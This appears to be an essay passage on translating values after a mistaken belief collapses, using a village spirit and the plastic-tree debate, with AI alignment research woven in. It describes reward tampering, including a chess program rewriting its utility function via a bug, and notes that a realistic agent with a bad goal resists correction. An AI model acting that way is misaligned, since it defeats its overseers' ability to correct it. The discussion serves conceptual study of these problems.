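If the council describes the role as "keeps people calm", the sedative fills it. If the council instead includes everything in the old stories, the role can only be filled by a being who has lived in the spring since before the first houses, knows every family by name and is pleased when the pool is clean. No unwanted substitute fits this description, but neither does anything else. Describing a living friend in that much detail rules out every impostor because only the friend fits, but the villagers would have no one left to fill the role.

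Let R be a list of conditions, and let S(R) be the set of available things that meet all of them. Adding a condition to R can remove things from S(R) but never add any. The council wants a list for which S(R) contains at least one thing and nothing the villagers would reject.

There is usually some list of conditions that rules out the bad substitutes. If the villagers would accept treated water and a yearly gathering, the council can describe that plan in enough detail that no other plan fits. But the council would already have to know which plan was right to write that description. It needs a rule for choosing conditions that doesn't depend on knowing the answer in advance.

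No list of effects can distinguish two plans that have exactly the same effects. If the villagers would accept one plan and reject the other, the council needs h, the part of a translated value that doesn't depend on the role. A defender of function-based translation who uses h concedes part of the objection.

### Plastic trees

In the early 1970s, Los Angeles County put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs in concrete planters along the middle of a major boulevard. A new culvert had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil there, too little for real trees. The plastic ones were factory-made leaves and branches wired to plumbing pipes. Vandals tore some of them down, and the county stopped planting more.

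In 1973 Martin Krieger asked in the journal *Science* what was wrong with plastic trees. According to Cameron (2007), in *What is wrong with plastic trees?*, Krieger wanted a middle ground between conservationists, who weigh the costs and benefits of using nature over time, and preservationists, who would protect wilderness whatever the cost. Krieger observed that people learn to want rare environments and that advertising can influence what they learn, so public policy could teach them to want environments that are cheap to provide. Plastic trees could give most people the feeling of experiencing nature.

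The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied to Krieger in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1976; preliminary version 1974). He grants that Krieger's conclusion is hard to avoid if satisfying human wants is the only measure of what is good. Real trees cost more than plastic ones and die more easily. If plastic trees satisfy people's wants just as well, at least after the right education, then by that measure there is no reason to plant real ones. Yet people still balk at this conclusion, and Tribe suspected that the analysis had left something out.

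He didn't think the analysts' methods were at fault. They can put a dollar value on the swimming and fishing that a cleaner river allows, as they did for the Delaware estuary. If someone thinks the river's own creatures matter too, analysts can treat the water quality that person demands as a fixed requirement and calculate the cost of meeting it.

The damage happens earlier, when people restate an obligation as a want. Tribe imagines someone who feels obliged to protect a wilderness from strip mining, at first out of sympathy for the animals and plants the mine would destroy. To be heard in court or in a planning office, they have to talk about the pleasure of future visitors or the crowding of other parks. Once the concern takes this form, it is easy to compare with the coal's dollar value. Tribe feared that people who argue this way for long enough will lose the sense of obligation that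 made them object.

That fear is a prediction about psychology, and it may be wrong. A campaigner can talk constantly about overcrowded parks and still care about the animals. But Tribe's argument applies to the village even if nobody's feelings change. The villagers wanted the spirit to be pleased. If the council starts by asking what the spirit did for the villagers, it has already described their concern for the spirit as a benefit to themselves, and listing more benefits won't put that concern back into the description.

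In *Artefacts and Functions*, Katz (1993) goes further and rejects functions as a basis for valuing nature. He holds that people make artefacts for a purpose and value them for serving it, whereas natural things have no purpose and can be valuable because they exist independently of human plans. Katz applies this to foresters who want to redesign forests on ecological principles. Even if they aimed only to reproduce the natural forest, and the new forest looked and developed just like it, the new forest would be an artefact because people designed it.

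Katz's two forests could do exactly the same things and still differ in value, so his criterion belongs entirely in h. It also doesn't seem to distinguish living trees from plastic ones in the Los Angeles dispute. Katz counts forest plantations as artefacts, so a living tree that the county planted in the middle of a road would seem to be one too. Anyone who prefers that tree to a plastic one needs another reason, such as that it is alive.

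### Requiring facts in the world

Krieger gave trees the role of producing a feeling. The easiest way to tighten such a role is to also require effects outside people's minds. A plastic tree may look green, but it doesn't remove carbon dioxide from the air. Similarly, the village council could require water that is safe to drink. Putting a sedative in untreated water fails this condition, and so does falsifying the survey, which leaves the water as it was. A defender can add the condition without conceding anything, because safe water is an effect like any other.

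But effects in the world can have unwanted substitutes too. *Plastic Trees Revisited* (2009), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, discussed a synthetic tree that was being tested and was designed to absorb carbon dioxide. Such a device does one of a tree's jobs in the world, and might do it better, but someone who loves walking in the woods would not want a hillside covered in them. The word "real" does not always exclude simulations either, since Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real.

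The condition is also hard to state for a machine. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines training an AI on videos of happy people. The goal that best fits this training is to produce more such videos, because videos are all the AI has received. But Armstrong believes that the goal of making actual people happy would fit almost as well. An AI with a good model of the world should connect the videos with happy people much more easily than with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He acknowledges that he hasn't proved this.

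Armstrong also hopes to find a formula that identifies wireheading without referring to human values. An agent that tampers with its reward changes a small, simple part of the world, whereas the goal behind the reward usually concerns a much larger part. He estimated about a 40% chance that a good enough formula exists. The council needs a rule of this kind, which it could apply without knowing which plans were acceptable. The formula would probably exclude the falsified survey, which changes only some ink on paper, but it might not exclude the sedative, since that changes every villager.

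The condition helps least with the spirit's favour itself, which was never a fact in the world. The council therefore has to require other facts and find some way of choosing them.

### Keeping the roles together

The belief in the spirit kept the water clean, comforted people in trouble and brought the village together. A council that measures only calm is testing for one of these effects, but it could require a replacement to provide them all. Similarly, Krieger proposed artificial nature partly for the sake of social justice, and Cameron argues that plastic or virtual-reality trees fail to achieve that aim. If so, they fail by Krieger's own standards, and the argument doesn't rely on natural trees having special value.

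If the council adds up a score for each effect, a large gain in calm can make up for foul water. Tribe noted that people don't trade everything off so smoothly. Most would not give up the air they need to breathe for even an unlimited right to pollute. The council could allow for this by setting a minimum for each effect and comparing only the plans that meet every minimum.

Even so, someone can assemble a package that meets each minimum separately. Tribe describes a San Francisco hotel with more than 100 real trees in its lobby and speakers in the branches playing recorded birdsong. That lobby would meet every requirement on a list made up of trees and the sound of birds. In the village, the package might be a water filter, a pill for the nerves and a hired crowd for the yearly feast.

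The villagers might object that these effects used to belong together, since they confided in the same spirit that looked after their water and came to their feast. The council could meet this objection by requiring one thing to do everything, but then treated water and a gathering would also fail, because they are two things. The description would again be too fine-grained, and perhaps nothing in the village would meet it.

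### Letting present values judge

A replacement can also change the people who judge it. After a month on the sedative, the villagers might well call it a great improvement. Krieger's idea of teaching people to want cheap environments raises the same worry, because people will accept almost any substitute they have learnt to want. The council could guard against this by using people's current values to judge each replacement, including its effect on those values.

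*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this rule in artificial agents that can rewrite their own goals. In one example, a chess program that gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Whether the program uses the bug depends on which utility function it applies to the future. To see why, suppose that it gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step before, and that honest play earns an average of 0.6 a step. These numbers are invented. Honest play is then worth

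0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9² × 0.6 + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6

After the rewrite, the program would have no reason to play well. Suppose it then earned only 0.1 a step by its old standard, for a total of 1. By its new standard, it would earn 1 a step, for a total of 10.

If the program evaluates each moment using the utility function it will have at that moment, it compares 10 with 6 and uses the bug. Everitt and colleagues call this a hedonistic agent. If it evaluates the whole future using its current utility function, it compares 1 with 6 and leaves its goal unchanged. They call this a realistic agent if it also correctly predicts how the rewrite would change its later behaviour.

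An agent is also in danger if it judges by its present utility function but ignores how changing that function would change its later behaviour. It expects to go on choosing as it does today whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent to rewriting its goal and may do so by accident. A villager makes this mistake if she tries the sedative for a week, confident that she will be just as free to refuse it the next week.

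Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will keep choosing optimally by its original standard, however it modifies itself. For an earlier result, Hibbard assumed that an agent modifies itself only when this strictly increases the value it expects. The newer proof holds without that assumption, even if the agent breaks ties at random.

The proof covers only changes to the agent's goal, so it doesn't rule out the chess program altering the chessboard software to report wins. If the original goal was bad, a realistic agent will resist anyone who tries to correct it. Most importantly for the village, the proof assumes that the old utility function can still evaluate the future. After an ontological crisis, part of it can't, because the wish for the spirit's favour can't be used to rank plans.

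So we have to judge a substitute by the villagers' other values. Sotala proposed a check of this kind for machines that learn what people value. Before acting, the machine would check whether the action itself, as well as its outcome, is acceptable under the person's values. The machine may not rewrite the person's brain if doing so is unacceptable under those values, however much reward the person would get afterwards. The villagers value their health and dislike being drugged, so the sedative fails this check. Many of them would also reject a simulated spirit that fooled them.

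The check may give different results depending on the order of the machine's questions. Sotala pointed out that resolving a dilemma may weaken people's intuitions on the losing side, which can affect how they resolve the next one. The villagers might approve a mild sedative for funerals, then one for bad winters, and eventually one for every day, although they would have refused the daily dose at the start. A realistic agent avoids this because it judges the whole sequence by the values it began with.

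But people who always judged by the values they began with could never improve them. On AXRP, Armstrong described how people got from the statement that all men are created equal to votes for women. He considered this a successful extension of a moral idea, although it conflicts with what the statement's writers intended. If people had judged every later step by the writers' values, they might have rejected votes for women. Sotala's check is more flexible because it allows a change of values that a person endorses on the basis of their existing values. The writers could have endorsed learning from argument without foreseeing where it would lead.

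This restriction gives up part of the functional approach. If two plans have the same effects on water, calm and company, the villagers can still approve one and reject the other because they dislike how the council would carry it out. The reason for choosing between the plans then comes from the villagers' approval, not from anything the spirit did.

### Growing up with the truth

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes asking what you would have come to value if you had always known the truth and nobody had suggested that you should panic about it. He thinks this test helps with moral responsibility, for example, where many people find it hard to reconcile their sense of freedom with physical laws that determine what happens. A good solution should look like something they would have taken for granted if they had grown up knowing about those laws.

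We can apply the test to the village by imagining another where nobody ever believed in a spirit. Its people care about clean water and one another. If a trader offered them a device that simulated the favour of a spirit, they would probably wonder why anybody wanted one. The test therefore gives the council a reason to reject the simulated spirit, the substitute that is hardest to exclude with other arguments.

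However, the result depends on the rest of the imagined upbringing. Children who grew up beside plastic trees, and always knew they were plastic, might be fond of them. The people over the hill, if they had drunk a sedative since birth, might know all about it and still find life without it unbearable. The test seems to work only if we change one belief and keep everything else the same, but the belief in the spirit influenced nearly everything in the village.

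The test can also rule out things that people want to keep. The people over the hill may never have started a yearly gathering, or may hold theirs at a market where nobody's grandparents met. It would be odd to tell the villagers that their gathering has no value because they would not have invented it if they had known the truth.

One way to limit the damage is to ask which values depended on the mistake. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice believes in private property but becomes troubled because property is made of atoms and her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her belief never depended on objects carrying labels that name their owners, so she can keep it and restate it in terms of atoms. Likewise, villagers who come to the gathering to see their neighbours can still value it, while those who came only to honour the spirit have more to reconsider.

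Yudkowsky didn't settle how far to take this. A superintelligence working out what somebody wants could keep the person's explicit moral theories unless that required an enormous stretch, distrust any theory the person reached by fragile reasoning, or start again from the feelings that came before any theory. Alice would not feel helped if the superintelligence threw out her beliefs about property without finding a factual mistake in them. But Yudkowsky also considered the argument that most explicit moral theories are incoherent, evil or both.

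The test also selects replacements by the valuer's feelings and history. The people over the hill never had a spirit, so they can tell the council only what people like the villagers care about, not what would fill the spirit's role.

### When several extensions fit

Armstrong's own approach is to extend a concept cautiously when the world turns out to be different than expected. He calls it "model splintering" when the concepts that define a goal no longer clearly apply, and "concept extrapolation" when an agent extends them to the new situation.

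Some concepts have only one plausible successor. A car in a new colour, for example, is still a car. The old concept of temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the way heat and cold feel. Other concepts have no real successor. The ancient Greeks' ideas of air and fire as elements make little sense in modern physics, although their prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds. Similarly, no modern concept replaces the spirit of the spring, but the advice to keep animals out of the pool is still good.

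Armstrong illustrates his method with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and the others have "sad". The AI can earn its reward by attending to either the face or the word, because they always agree. Later it learns to change the words, so it can produce a sad face labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the AI to detect then that the face and the word no longer always agree, and to list both as possible goals.

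New experience shows which things can occur separately. Suppose an AI sees some pictures of two 0s, one above the other, and some of two 1s arranged the same way. A person would say each picture has two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also serve as a feature. If the AI later sees many pictures of a 0 above a 1, it learns that the difference between top and bottom is worth attending to.

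The village's discovery about the spirit reveals this kind of separation. Clean water, calm, company and the sense of being well thought of used to occur together, and now they can occur separately. A cautious council would list them all as possible meanings of "the spirit's favour" rather than choose whichever was easiest to provide.

It could then look for a plan that does reasonably well on every interpretation. Armstrong suggests, as a placeholder for a better method, adding up the logarithms of the scores. Suppose one plan scores 6 for calm, 6 for water and 6 for company, while another scores 10, 1 and 9. The second has the higher total, 20 to 18, but adding logarithms ranks plans by the product of their scores, which favors the first, 216 to 90. High scores on some interpretations therefore can't easily make up for a very low score on another.

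This method doesn't work when two interpretations are directly opposed. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, asked about someone who wants a large bank balance. One extension of this wish is to want a large balance forever. Another is to want a large balance until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a small one after that. From then on, anything good by one standard is bad by the other. Armstrong replied that an agent should ignore such reversals unless it has some evidence for them, because human preferences don't usually change like that.

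The village may have real evidence of a conflict. Some villagers want never to be deceived again, and others desperately want to believe in the spirit as they used to. Each group gives the lowest possible score to a plan that guarantees what the other wants. The council can't find a plan that both groups like by combining the scores differently, although it could let people choose for themselves.

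The council could also ask the villagers what they meant. Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for present-day AI systems and doesn't expect it to work in the end. He thinks listing the right interpretation is harder than choosing it from the list. If the council never thinks of "being in someone's good opinion", it won't ask about it. The villagers may not know the answer either. Tribe considered the possibility that people's ends are often vague and become definite only as they look for ways to achieve them. In that case, asking "Was it the calm you wanted, or the company?" may partly create the preference the council is trying to discover.

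Caution doesn't remove the need for values from outside the role. Armstrong pointed out that we want concepts to extend well, and that we judge "well" by our values, which we also have to extend. If the council decides that the spirit's favour means clean water rather than calm, it can't justify that choice by what the spirit did, because belief in the spirit produced both.

### The council adds its conditions

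Under its original rule, the council would falsify the survey. Suppose it adds the condition that the water must be safe to drink, meaning free of dirt and drugs. This rules out the sedative and the falsified survey, and treated water with a yearly gathering becomes the best of the three original plans.

Then someone proposes that the council treat the water but cancel the gathering, and give every household a device that simulates the company of cheerful neighbours. People would feel a little calmer than after a real gathering, where there are always a few quarrels, and nobody would have to bring the herds down from the hills.

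| Plan | Score | Cost | Score minus cost | Safe water? | Real meetings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified survey | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | No | No |
| Sedative in untreated water | 9 | 1 | 8 | No | No |
| Treated water and simulated companions | 8.5 | 2 | 6.5 | Yes | No |
| Treated water and a yearly gathering | 8 | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The simulated companions win by 6.5 to 5. The council has to require real meetings as well before it will choose the gathering.

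The winning score falls from 9.9 to 6.5 and then to 5 as the plans get better. A condition can never raise the best available score because it only removes options, so a council that judged its conditions by their effect on the score would repeal them all.

Each condition also excludes only the plans that violate it. The council required safe water to rule out the sedative, and real meetings to rule out the simulated companions. Somebody could still propose a five-minute meeting at which the council hands out sedative pills, which would meet both conditions. A few conditions might be enough for a village council, which may soon run out of such ideas, but they are less likely to be enough for a machine that searches thousands of plans.

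The timing of the conditions also matters. If the council had written both at the start, it would have chosen the gathering immediately. If it adds them only after something goes wrong, the villagers may have to live with the simulated companions first. After a few years, some may have lost the habit of visiting their neighbours, and younger ones may never have acquired it. They might see nothing wrong with the plan and never ask for real meetings. The council therefore needs to consult the villagers' present values before it tries a replacement that could change those values.

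Safe water and real meetings are effects in the world, so the council can require them without using h. But the belief in the spirit produced real meetings and the feeling of company together, so a list of its effects would include both. The council required the meetings because the villagers want to see one another, and they would have wanted this even if no one had told them about a spirit.
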